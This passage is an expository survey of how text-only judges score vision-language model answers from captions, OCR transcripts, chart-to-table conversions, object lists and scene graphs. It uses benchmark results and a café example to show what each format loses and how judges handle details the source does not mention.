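Scores were more than 20 points higher with the reference captions than with the images, so text can be the better input for a model that reads images poorly. But the correct answers in the paper's examples are worded much like the reference captions, which may explain part of the gap. With captions that a model wrote without knowing the questions, scores were 5 to 7 points lower than with the images. Both captioners were weak by late-2026 standards, and the best current models would presumably keep more of the information in the images.

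### When captions beat the frames

Answering questions from captions is not always worse than answering from the images themselves. *CapMem* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 75 first-person videos totaling 33.7 hours. People wrote 1,000 four-option questions about the videos, such as where an object ended up or what someone did at a certain moment. Twelve models answered in two ways. In one, the model received frames from the video, up to 768 for most models. In the other, it first captioned the whole video in 30- or 60-second pieces and then answered using only those captions.

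Eight of the twelve models did better from 30-second captions than from video. GPT-5.2 rose from 37.3% with video to 52.0% with captions. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model on video, scored 58.8% with video on a subset of the questions and 55.7% with captions on all of them. On videos over 20 minutes, ten of the twelve models did better with 30-second captions, but on shorter videos models generally did worse with captions.

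The captions had covered more of the video than the frame limit allowed, so Liang and colleagues repeated the test on six Qwen models, using the same frames for the captions and the direct input. Captions of 30-second pieces still helped on the long videos, by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 6.1). With 60-second pieces, the gain was 2.6 points and the interval just included zero. On videos of 20 minutes or less, the 60-second captions did about 5 points worse than the frames, with an interval that excluded zero.

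A plausible explanation is that a model has trouble finding the right moment among hundreds of frames, and timestamped text is easier to search. When there is less to search, this benefit shrinks and the lost detail matters more. The 30-second captions probably do better than the 60-second ones because each caption has the same maximum length, so captioning every 30 seconds instead of every 60 allows twice as much text about the video.

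Liang and colleagues also sorted their questions by whether they involved objects, attributes, spatial relations or actions. GPT-5.2 did better with 30-second captions on all four types, and Gemini 3 Flash did better with video on all four. The weakness of captions on spatial relations, which Yang and colleagues found with photographs, therefore depends partly on how well the model handles the visual input itself. A model that struggles with long video will miss spatial details in the video too.

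Accuracy also depended heavily on the model that read the captions. Replacing a 2-billion-parameter reader with a 27-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on the same 30-second captions. With the reader held fixed, the gap between the best and worst captioner was 2 to 6 points. A stronger text judge can therefore get more out of an imperfect caption, as long as the caption contains the relevant fact.

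Judging photographs from captions is more like judging short videos than long ones. A single image gives a vision model little to search through, so captions lose the main benefit they had for long videos, and the judge still lacks whatever the caption left out.

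## Small text, page layout and chart values

Much of what matters on a document, a product page or a chart is already text or numbers, so it ought to be easier to put into words than a photograph. The wording does tend to survive, but small print, layout and chart values often don't. Yang and colleagues report these average scores for questions that a reader answered from captions alone:

| What the questions concern | Score |
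|---|---|
| Document content | 82% |
| Document structure | 60–65% |
| Chart axis labels | 62% |
| Chart legends | 58% |
| Chart data points | 55% |
| Brand names on products | 85% |
| Fine print on products | 68% |
| Product specifications | 65% |

These are averages over 24 models available in 2025, some of them weak. With GPT-5's captions, the reader scored 90.8% on document questions overall. The figures are also rough. The paper's summary table gives 75.5% for chart questions overall, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 62% or below in three chart subcategories. The table is consistent with the other figures in showing structure as the weakest part of documents, at 64.7% against 79.0% for content.

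A captioning prompt that listed the kinds of information to cover lowered GPT-5's document score to 72.4%, apparently because the model filled in the list instead of describing the page. Developers usually use OCR when a judge needs exact wording.

### How OCR reads a page

A traditional OCR system works in three steps:

1. It finds the regions of the image that contain writing.
2. It converts the shapes in each region into characters.
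3. It arranges the regions in a reading order and outputs one stream of text.

Newer document parsers, which convert whole pages, often do all of this in a single model, but they still make errors of each kind.

The first step loses small, faint or distorted text. In *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images*, Vu, Duong and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model answer questions from a whole image, then added overlapping squares cut from the same image and had the model vote on the answer. Adding the squares and the vote raised its score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, by more than 7 points. The squares contained no new detail, so the model had been overlooking text that it could read.

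*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 parsers and vision-language models on 1,475 computer-generated pages. Each page had a clean version, a digitally degraded version and one that was photographed or otherwise recaptured. In a slanted photograph of a creased menu, one parser dropped "Hazelnut" from a list of ingredients, although it had read the word correctly in the other two versions. This transcript would give a text judge no evidence to support an answer that warns someone with a nut allergy.

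The second step produces wrong characters, which do the most harm in numbers. A judge can usually guess what "cappuccimo" should be, but a misread price still looks plausible. If OCR reads the café's £3.80 as £3.30, the transcript supports the wrong answer. In the same tests, a parser changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370, but kept the correct amount in words elsewhere on the page, so a careful judge could have noticed the conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a clearly legible "+11%" into "112%" on an unevenly lit page, though it read the other two versions correctly. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misplaced decimal point that turns an interest rate of 2.0% into 0.2%.

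Common accuracy measures hardly register such mistakes. DocVQA's measure is based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

The score becomes zero if half or more of the characters need changing. "£3.30" differs from "£3.80" in one character out of five, so it scores 0.8. The wrong shipping total, with one wrong character out of eight, would score 0.875. A developer who picks a parser by its average text similarity can therefore end up with one that gets important digits wrong.

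### Keeping every word and losing the rows

The third step has to turn a two-dimensional page into a one-dimensional text. Suppose the café also has a price list with two columns, and nobody has filled in the price of a mocha:

| Drink | Price |
|---|---|
| Flat white | £3.80 |
| Mocha | |
| Iced latte | £4.20 |
| Tea | £2.50 |

A parser that reads down one column and then the other produces "Flat white, Mocha, Iced latte, Tea, £3.80, £4.20, £2.50". Every word and number is there. But the transcript has four drinks and three prices, and it doesn't show which drink has no price. Even if the judge assumes that the prices follow the order of the drinks, there are four possibilities:

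| Drink without a price | Drink that costs £4.20 |
|---|---|
| Flat white | Iced latte |
| Mocha | Iced latte |
| Iced latte | Mocha |
| Tea | Mocha |

If one answer gives £4.20 for the iced latte and another gives it for the mocha, each fits two of the four cases. The judge has to guess or use background knowledge of coffee prices. A row-by-row transcript would have placed £4.20 right after "Iced latte", and one that kept the table's cells would also have shown the gap.

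*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* describes a parser that dropped the $3,845.00 cell from the total row of a medical bill and stretched the neighbouring label to fill the space. The same amount appeared in the next table, so a search for the number would still have found it.

Column headers matter as much as cells. If a parser swaps the "small" and "large" headers in a price list, it matches every price to the wrong size, even though it has copied the numbers correctly. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues point out that standard table scores penalise this error only mildly but heavily penalise reordering rows, which is harmless. Their measure treats each row as a record whose values belong to named columns. This is closer to a text judge's task, because answering questions about tables usually means finding the value in a particular row and column.

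A judge with a checklist can also miss layout errors. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (Ji, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page shows car listings in four columns, but the caption describes a two-column grid. The checklist only required the caption to mention a grid of cars, so the judge passed it.

### Strike-outs, bold type and labels

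Plain text also drops formatting that changes the meaning. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues give the example of a sale tag with $49.99 struck out and $39.99 in bold. The transcript reads "$49.99 $39.99", which looks like two valid prices, so a judge could accept an answer that gives the old one. A raised footnote number can also merge with the word before it, so "note¹" becomes "note1".

A transcript can lose the link between a label and its object in the same way. If three pastries stand behind three price cards, OCR gives the prices but not which pastry each one belongs to. A caption might name the pastries but leave out the prices. Combining the two texts still doesn't match pastries to prices unless one of them gives positions. A transcript can also miss which box is ticked on a form. "Nut allergy: Yes No" keeps the printed words but omits the tick, the only part the customer added.

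ParseBench measures several of these losses separately, on about 2,000 pages from insurance, finance and government documents. ParseBench's developers also make LlamaParse, the top scorer, and they ran the general vision-language models on low-cost settings. The table shows 6 of the 14 systems tested.

| System | Text | Tables | Formatting | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse Agentic | 89.7 | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
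| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2 | 89.9 | 58.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 87.6 | 74.7 | 64.2 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 82.3 | 69.8 | 45.8 | 30.1 |
| Dots OCR 1.5 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 47.0 | 0.9 |
| AWS Textract | 74.8 | 84.6 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Dots OCR has the best text score of all 14 systems and the worst chart score. Most of the specialised parsers either skip charts or output their printed words as loose text, without a table of values. A judge given such a transcript may find the chart's title and axis labels but nothing to check a number against.

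Scores also depend on the condition of the page. On the generated pages, the 58 systems averaged 63.8 out of 100 across the three versions, and the best averaged 79.7. Average scores were 11.6 points lower on the recaptured pages than on the clean ones. The drop was 9.3 points for general vision-language models and 14.2 for multi-stage parsers, so a parser that scores highest on clean scans may not be the best choice for phone photographs.

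Some documents are too hard for either OCR systems or vision-language models to transcribe reliably. In *DISCO*, Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026) tested both on French medical prescriptions, and both made about 65 character errors for every 100 characters of text. A text judge should not score answers about such pages.

### From bars to numbers

A caption of a chart usually keeps the trend and drops the values. "Sales rose through the week" may be true, but it is consistent with any answer whose values go up. A chart-to-table converter tries to recover the values.

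If the chart prints a value above each bar, this is mostly a matter of OCR. Otherwise, the converter has to estimate the value from the axis. Let $y$ be the pixel row of the bar's top, and let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the rows of two axis marks with values $v_0$ and $v_1$. On an ordinary linear axis, the bar's value is

$$v = v_0 + (v_1 - v_0)\,\frac{y_0 - y}{y_0 - y_1}$$

Suppose a chart's vertical axis has 0 at pixel row 500 and 100 at row 100, so each pixel represents 0.25 units. A bar that ends at row 180 has a value of 80. If the converter places the top of the bar 12 pixels too low, it reads the value as 77. The same 3-unit error would be 30% on a bar of 10. Misreading the axis label 100 as 1,000 would cause a larger error, multiplying every value in the table by ten.

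Early converters such as ChartOCR did steps like these with separate components and hand-written rules, which often failed on unfamiliar chart styles. Google's DePlot (2022) used one model to write out the whole table, which a language model then read. Today's general vision-language models can do the same on request, but they still have trouble with the geometry. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested them on varied charts without printed values. Most models got the rows and columns right but the numbers wrong. One person they interviewed had noticed models repeating a value in several consecutive cells. Users could easily spot missing data, but they couldn't tell whether the values were accurate. A text judge is in a worse position because it has only the table and can't check it against the chart.

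Even when a chart is converted to a table with perfect values, the table normally omits colours, so the judge can't check a claim about "the blue line" unless the table also records which series is blue. If the converter matches the legend to the wrong lines, it assigns correct values to the wrong series. The table often omits uncertainty bars as well. If a chart shows averages of 80 and 77 with wide, overlapping bars, a table with only the averages would support an answer that calls the first group clearly higher, and the judge would have no reason to prefer a more cautious one.

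### One misread bar and a 5% tolerance

Suppose a bar chart without printed values shows that a café sold 80 cups on Monday. Answer A gives 80 and answer B gives 75. The judge has only the converter's table, with a value $r$ for Monday. It could prefer the answer closest to $r$, or it could accept any answer $a$ within 5%:

$$\frac{|a - r|}{r} \le 0.05$$

ChartQA, a widely used set of questions about charts, applies the same 5% rule to numerical answers, but there $r$ is the reference answer. Here it is an estimate that may itself be wrong. (The numbers below are invented.)

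| Value in the table | Error of A (80) | Error of B (75) | Closest | Accepted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 6.3% | A | A only |
| 77 | 3.9% | 2.6% | B | both |
| 72 | 11.1% | 4.2% | B | B only |

When the converter reads the bar as 77, a judge that picks the closest answer chooses B, which is wrong. With the tolerance, A and B tie, so A no longer loses, but B isn't penalized for its error. When the converter reads 72, the tolerance doesn't help, because A fails and B passes. The correct answer passes under this rule only if the table's value lies between 76.2 and 84.2.

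A wider tolerance would protect A from larger misreadings, but it would also accept more wrong answers. Even with a perfect table, the 5% rule accepts an answer of 77. The rule also makes no sense for years, since 5% of 2020 is 101 years. ChartQAPro, a harder successor to ChartQA, therefore requires years to match exactly.

Tolerances don't help with comparisons either. If the café sold 78 cups on Tuesday and slightly more on Monday, but the converter reads Monday's bar as 77, the table contradicts the correct claim that Monday was busier. The judge can't apply a tolerance to that claim because it contains no number. When two bars are nearly the same height, a small misreading can reverse which answer the judge prefers.

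### How accurate chart conversion is now

Scores on older chart tests can make conversion look easier than it is. Most charts in ChartQA print their values, as *In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025) points out, so a model can answer many of the questions by reading text, but real charts often omit them. *ChartAB* (Bansal, Soselia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could extract a chart's data, locate its elements and recognise their attributes, and found that the models still did not perceive details accurately.

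A small specialised model can extract chart values more accurately than a much larger general one. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) compared converters on 1,801 English and Chinese charts, scoring how closely the entries in each extracted table matched the true ones. The paper's own parser, PaddleOCR-VL, scored 0.84 out of 1, against 0.73 for Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters. The parser's developers also built the test set, so the comparison may favour PaddleOCR-VL.

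ParseBench requires an exact match for printed values and normally allows an error of 1% for estimated ones. The best system recovered 78.1% of the data points checked, labels included, so even its tables would have a wrong or missing value for about one point in five. The 1% limit is strict for bars with no printed value, and some of the failures would pass at 5%.

Converting the same chart several times and combining the results can make the extracted values more accurate. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Maimuna S. (2026) had a model produce several tables for one chart, lined them up and took the median of each cell. If five attempts at one bar gave 77, 79, 80, 81 and 96, the median would be 80, while the mean would be 82.6. The method improved accuracy by up to 23% in relative terms on dense charts made from World Bank data. It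 can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as reading the full height of a stacked bar as the value of its top segment.

### Answering from the parsed page or from its image

The most important comparison for a text judge is between a model that reads a parsed page and one that sees the page itself. Benkirane and colleagues tested three methods. In the first, an OCR system transcribed the page and a language model answered from the text. In the second, a vision-language model wrote the transcript instead. In the third, a vision-language model answered directly from the image. They scored each method by how often its reply contained the reference answer.

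| Documents | OCR text | Text from a vision-language model | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned forms and letters (DocVQA) | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| Infographics | 75.4% | 71.1% | 78.5% |
| Multi-page documents (DUDE) | 56.2% | 55.5% | 49.8% |

The image route did best on single pages and worst on multi-page documents. Each test set had fewer than 500 questions, so the gap of one to three points on forms and letters could be chance. The 7-point loss on infographics is more informative, because the second and third routes both began with a vision-language model processing the image. Converting the page to text probably removed the spatial cues that connect an infographic's numbers to its pictures.

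Descriptive captions do worse than transcripts on documents, although the figures come from different models and scoring rules. Ji and colleagues had a text-only model answer questions using captions from six models. It scored 69 to 79 on DocVQA and 61 to 64 on ChartQA. Their training method raised the document score by 10 points and the chart score by only 3. One plausible reason is that a captioner can learn to copy more of a page's text but may lack the skill to read unlabelled values from a chart.

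Text has an advantage over images on long documents partly because it makes information easier to find. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model 16 page images and asked about a passage on one of them. The model answered 35.0% of the questions correctly. Adding OCR text from the same pages raised this to 50.6%, and adding the exact text stored in the PDF files raised it to 69.1%, so OCR provided less than half the gain from the exact text. Crops of the relevant passages, at the same resolution as the page images, helped nearly as much as the OCR text, which suggests that the model could read the words but had trouble finding them. Larger models from the same family benefited less from the added text.

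On a separate set of questions about long documents, adding extracted text to the page images raised the model's accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was ordinary text but lowered it by 4.6 points when the evidence was a chart or figure. Xia and colleagues attribute the loss to transcripts that flatten a chart's structure. In another of their experiments, text from unrelated documents had no detectable effect, so the harm seems to come from text that looks relevant but omits the part that matters. A text judge that receives a chart's loose labels and numbers has the same misleading evidence and no image to check it against.

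## Object lists, bounding boxes and scene graphs

A perception model can fill in a fixed format, such as an object list or a scene graph, instead of writing a free-text caption or transcript. These formats are short, and a program can often check an answer against them, but each can record only some kinds of fact.

### The café photograph in four formats

The table below describes the café photograph in four ways. A bounding box is an upright rectangle around an object. Its four numbers here are the pixel positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges. (The coordinates are invented.)

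| Format | Description |
|---|---|
| Labels only | board, counter, cup, till |
| Labels with counts | 1 board, 1 counter, 3 cups, 1 till |
| Labels with boxes | board [420, 60, 700, 200]; counter [0, 480, 1000, 700]; cup [100, 420, 170, 500]; cup [200, 425, 270, 505]; cup [300, 420, 370, 500]; till [520, 300, 760, 510] |
| Scene graph | (cups, count, three); (cups, on, counter); (till, on, counter); (cups, left of, till); (board, above, counter) |

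The bare labels fit both answer A (three cups on the left, £3.80) and answer B (four cups on the right, £3.30). The counts are enough to reject B. The boxes also show that all the cups are to the left of the till as the viewer sees it, because the rightmost cup ends at pixel 370 and the till starts at pixel 520. The scene graph gives this relation directly, so the judge doesn't have to compare coordinates.

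None of the four descriptions includes the price. A scene graph could record it as (flat white, price, £3.80), but only if the model that built the graph had read the board.

| | Object presence | Count | Position | Attribute | Relation | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Labels with counts | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Labels with boxes | yes | by counting boxes | yes | no | left, right, above, below | no |
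| Scene graph | yes | if recorded | if recorded | if recorded | if recorded | if recorded |

Each "yes" applies only to objects that the perception model detected and has a word for.

Boxes show where things are in the image but not how far away they are. A small box may mean a small cup or a distant one, and when two boxes overlap, the coordinates don't show which object is in front. A cup has the same box whether it is full or empty, china or paper, and a box around a barista doesn't show where the barista is looking.

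Pixel sizes can also mislead a judge. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GAVIE, an earlier benchmark whose judge reads box coordinates. When asked whether a buckle's width and height were 50, the model replied that the size was hard to determine, which is a reasonable answer to give from a photograph. The judge gave it 2 out of 5 because the annotation listed a width and height of 19.

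Counting boxes gives the number of detections, which may differ from the number of objects. If one of three cups partly hides another and the detector finds only two, the list contradicts the correct answer. Dense annotations can cause overcounting, because several overlapping boxes may cover the same object.

### Mistakes in the object list

Even careful human lists contain errors. COCO's annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every image, so in principle any of the 80 that they didn't label is absent. POPE, a widely used hallucination test, relies on this to mark answers to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the labels for POPE's 500 images:

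| Original label | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Object absent | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Many of the wrong "present" labels came from lookalikes, such as parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "absent" labels mostly involved objects that were hard to see, including people behind glass and chairs hidden by a tennis player. Of the "absent" labels, 0.3% were wrong for objects picked at random and 2.2% for objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The higher figure is more relevant to a judge, because a policy describing a café is more likely to mention a chair than a giraffe.

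Even at these low rates, label errors can account for most of the penalties that a good policy receives. *SpecLook* (2026), a system that chooses where in an image a model should look, gave 234 single-view answers on POPE that were wrong under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these answers are right, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong.

An object list's errors are concentrated among the questions where it disagrees with the policy being trained. Suppose the list is wrong about 3% of yes/no questions and the policy is wrong about 2%, independently. The list is wrong and the policy right in $0.03 \times 0.98 = 2.9\%$ of cases, and the reverse is true in $0.02 \times 0.97 = 1.9\%$. The policy is therefore right in about 60% of their disagreements. As the policy improves, this share rises, and a fixed object list becomes less useful for training it.

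### A vocabulary of 80 objects

An object list can also fail because it has no word for something. CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced as a measure of invented objects, considers only COCO's 80 kinds. It uses string matching instead of a language model. A program picks out the COCO objects that a caption mentions and computes

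$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

One caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the photograph. One of the three objects in the caption is invented, so the score is 0.33.

CHAIR decides what is in an image by combining COCO's object labels with the objects named in COCO's human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made models seem to hallucinate more than they did. People often leave objects out of captions, and the labels include "dining table" but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call tables.

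A synonym list maps other words to the 80 kinds. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all become "dog", so a model that writes "dog" isn't penalised when the human caption has "puppy". But a model also isn't penalised for calling a poodle a chihuahua.

In the café example, COCO's 80 object categories include cups but not tills. Answers A and B both mention a cup, and both get a CHAIR score of zero, the best possible score. CHAIR would penalize an answer for mentioning an umbrella that isn't in the image, because umbrellas are one of the 80 categories, but not for mentioning a coffee grinder that isn't there.

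ALOHa, from Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, removes the fixed vocabulary. It works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the objects from the caption and from human reference captions, and an object detector adds what it finds in the image.
2. An embedding model turns each object's name into a vector, so that names with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. An algorithm pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects to make the total similarity as high as possible. An object with a poor match is probably invented.

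The whole caption gets the score of its worst-matched object.

Petryk and colleagues tested how often each measure could point to an invented object in a caption known to contain an error:

| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| COCO images, errors labelled by experts | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| Objects swapped, wider vocabulary | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Objects swapped, COCO vocabulary | 79.0% | 40.0% |

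CHAIR's string matching works better when the vocabulary fits, because it treats "bus" and "car" as different words, while ALOHa's embedding model treats them as similar. Both measures did badly on the expert-labelled captions, partly because some of the errors there involve verbs or relations. Removing the detector lowered ALOHa's result on that set only from 20.3% to 19.6%, so nearly all the useful evidence came from the human captions, which a text judge usually doesn't have for new images.

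ALOHa also converts plurals to singulars and removes duplicates, because it is meant to check only whether an object is present. "Three cups" and "four cups" both become "cup", so ALOHa can't use the number to distinguish answer A from answer B.

### Training on a detector's list

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) used CHAIR to create training data. A vision-language model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a detector listed the COCO objects in the image. If an answer mentioned a COCO object that the detector hadn't found, that object counted as invented. The answer with the lower CHAIR score became the preferred one, and the team discarded ties. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the remaining pairs, about 70,000, using direct preference optimization.

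On AMBER, a hallucination test, training in the strongest setting reduced the share of answers with at least one invented object from 35.0% to 14.7%. It also reduced the share of annotated objects that the answers mentioned, from 51.7% to 46.6%.

The scoring rule probably contributed to the second drop. It gives no direct credit for covering more of the image, and each extra object an answer names may be one that the detector missed. Two answers that mention the same objects but disagree about their number or position also get equal scores, and tied pairs are left out of the training set.

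### A label list plus a human answer

In MMHal-Bench, the judge received labels from a larger vocabulary and a reference answer. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 96 questions about photographs from OpenImages, a large labelled image collection. The questions cover 12 kinds of subject and eight kinds of difficulty, such as counting, spatial relations and objects that aren't there. The team chose questions that made an early version of LLaVA hallucinate.

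The judge was GPT-4, which at the time accepted only text through its public interface. It received the names of the image's contents, the question, a human answer and the model's answer. It wrote a short analysis and gave a rating from 0 to 6, where a rating below 3 meant the answer contained a hallucination.

In one of the prompt's worked examples, the question is how many cats are visible, and the listed contents are "Lynx, Cat". These labels contribute little, because they might mean one animal with two names, two animals, or a dozen. The human answer gives the number as two, which lets the judge reject an answer of one.

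GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether responses from two models contained a hallucination. This is good evidence for judging against a human answer written for the same question, but it doesn't show that the labels alone would be enough. The human answer also leaves things out, and Prabhu and colleagues give an example in which the judge penalised a correct answer for adding that two of the four people in a picture were children.

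A developer can give the judge much more detail by attaching a phrase to each box. Visual Genome, a large set of annotated photographs, has many such region descriptions for every image. In GPT-4 evaluations that use them, the judge reads the full list and marks each sentence of a model's description as correct or hallucinated. The instructions let it decline to judge only subjective matters such as atmosphere. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it departs from the annotations on quantity, colour, location, activity or direction, and the prompt specifically warns about objects that the annotations don't mention. A correct mention of a plant could therefore count as an error if no annotator had described the plant.

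### Scene graphs as checklists

A scene graph can record which object has which property, which matters most when an image contains several objects of the same kind. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture with three figures, one of whom is pouring water. One description says the wrong figure is pouring, yet SPICE and CAPTURE, two older measures that use scene graphs, both score it higher than a better description. According to the paper, these measures ignore which object a detail belongs to.

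Their own method, PoSh, builds one graph from the description under test and another from a reference description. A text-only language model with 14 billion parameters then answers a question about each item. It checks whether the reference supports the items in the description, to find mistakes, and whether the description includes the items in the reference, to find omissions. The questions identify objects by their details, such as "the woman in white", to distinguish similar figures.

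The team compared PoSh with the judgments of art history students on descriptions of artworks. Its rank correlation with the students' overall ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5 without the image and 0.51 for GPT-4o with the image. All three had references written by experts at the US National Gallery of Art, which average 251 words. GPT-4o's descriptions covered only about half the visual information in these references. If GPT-4o had written the references, the checklist would have lacked many of the items that made PoSh accurate.

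Ananthram and colleagues also used PoSh as a reward to train a small vision-language model. People compared its descriptions with those of a model trained by ordinary imitation, on a scale from −2 to 2. The PoSh-trained model's descriptions scored +0.43 for missing fewer details, −0.24 for making more mistakes, and a small +0.14 overall, though the comparison used only 40 pairs. Compagnoni and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer invented objects but less coverage. Much of the difference is probably because PoSh rewards coverage and CHAIR doesn't.

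### Checking answers against a graph and the image

Prabhu and colleagues built PROVE partly because a judge given a short caption can penalise correct extra details, such as the breed of some puppies. They started from 5,000 photographs with human captions that averaged 136 words and had gone through three rounds of annotation. A language model had already turned each caption into a scene graph with an average of 40.9 tuples, each of which is an object, an attribute of an object, or a relation between two objects.

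A graph made this way leaves out whatever its caption leaves out. Ten objects also form 45 pairs, and the average graph has fewer tuples than that, so it can't cover every relation in a busy scene.

GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from the graphs, along with short programs that looked up each answer in the graph. After discarding pairs that failed this or later checks, the team had 10,600 questions. To score a model's reply, a language model turns it into tuples as well, and PROVE calculates two numbers:

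$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{\text{reference tuples found in the reply}}{\text{all reference tuples}}$$

$$\text{truthfulness} = \frac{\text{reply tuples found in the caption's graph or the image}}{\text{all reply tuples}}$$

PROVE's helpfulness score ignores reference tuples that only repeat the question. To check the image, PROVE uses Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a phrase describes.

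Suppose someone asks how many cups are in the café and what a flat white costs, and the policy replies that there are three cups beside a plant. The reply gives one of the two requested facts, so its helpfulness is 50%. It contains four tuples: the cups, their number, the plant, and the relation between the cups and the plant. If the caption's graph has no plant, the graph supports only the first two. Truthfulness is then 50% without checking the image, and 100% if the detector confirms the other two in the image.

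PROVE's scores for replies from four models correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness. GPT-4o-mini, used as an ordinary judge, reached 0.58 and 0.30. Without the image check, PROVE underestimated truthfulness by 15%, and its correlation with human truthfulness ratings fell to 0.39. Even long, carefully checked human captions evidently leave out many things that models correctly mention. Some of the underestimate may also come from imperfect matching, which can miss correct claims that the captions word differently.

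The image check also makes errors. With it, PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11%, mainly because the detector accepted false claims. Replacing the detector with another vision model lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.45.

Among the 12 models tested, GPT-4o had the highest helpfulness score (57.9), and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, had the highest truthfulness score (87.3). LLaVA's replies were less detailed and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.1, so combining them into a single number would obscure the difference between helpfulness and truthfulness.

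PROVE also penalizes errors in numbers and written words only lightly, because it compares tuples by the similarity of their embeddings. GPT-4o scored 78 out of 100 for helpfulness after counting four dark stripes on a wall that has five. When a pocket watch showed 8:30, an answer of 10:10 scored 74. Answer B could therefore score well even if the café's graph recorded three cups and a price of £3.80. A developer could avoid this by requiring exact matches for counts, times and prices, after converting "three" and "3" to the same form.

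## Whether the judge takes an unmentioned detail as false or unknown

In an illustration by Prabhu and colleagues, a photograph shows four labradoodle puppies, and its caption mentions four puppies on a light blue rug. Asked how many puppies there are, a model replies that there are four labradoodle puppies. The reply is correct, but a text judge gives it 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't specify "labradoodle".

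The caption neither supports nor contradicts the puppy's breed, so the judge couldn't check it and counted it as an error. This example is made up, but the MMHal-Bench judge made the same mistake with a real answer, penalising the correct detail that two of four people were children.

### Ways to read a missing fact

Database researchers faced this problem long before text judges existed. In *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) illustrate it with a small database of actors and films that has no entry for Leonard Nimoy in *Star Wars*. A closed-world reading takes the missing entry to mean that Nimoy wasn't in the film, while an open-world reading treats the matter as unknown. The open-world reading is safer when records are incomplete. Freebase, a large public database of the time, listed no place of birth for 71% of the people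 in it, and a strict closed-world reading would imply that those people had no place of birth.

The local closed-world reading is a compromise. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes it as treating missing facts as unknown by default, but as false for certain kinds of fact. For example, a film database might list every director but only the leading actors. Anyone not listed as a director then didn't direct the film, but someone not listed as an actor may still have had a smaller role.

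The same readings apply to a description of an image:

- **Closed-world:** whatever the description doesn't state is false.
- **Open-world:** whatever the description doesn't state is unknown.
- **Local closed-world:** an unstated fact is false if the description covers that kind of fact completely, and unknown otherwise.

CHAIR uses a local closed-world reading, with COCO's 80 kinds of object as the closed part.

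A language model may also accept an unmentioned claim because it is plausible. It might accept that a flat white costs £3.30 but not that it costs £33. An open-world reading would leave both claims unresolved.

Natural language inference, the task of deciding how one text bears on another, has standard labels for these situations. A description *entails* a claim if it gives enough evidence that the claim is true, and *contradicts* it if it gives enough evidence that the claim is false. Otherwise the label is *neutral*. The readings differ only in the last row of this table:

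| Description and claim | Closed-world | Open-world | Local closed-world | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | true | true | true | true |
| Contradiction | false | false | false | false |
| Neutral | false | unknown | false where coverage is complete, otherwise unknown | true if plausible |

A judge that outputs a number still has to convert "unknown" into points. Suppose an answer makes three claims, of which the caption supports two and doesn't mention the third. If the score is the share of supported claims, a closed-world judge gives it 2/3. An open-world judge could drop the third claim and give 2/2, or award half credit and give 2.5/3. The penalty for a definite error is another choice. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), for example, ranks a false claim as worse than a missing detail.

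The judge's instructions can favour one reading. *LongRM* (2025) trains reward models to score answers about long documents, using a few key clues from each document. Its prompt tells the model to ignore outside knowledge and consider only whether the clues support the answer's statements. This is close to a closed-world rule, which treats anything unstated as false, and it suits a test of whether an answer sticks to its source. If a caption replaced the clues, the same instruction would penalise an answer for saying "labradoodle" when the caption didn't mention the breed.

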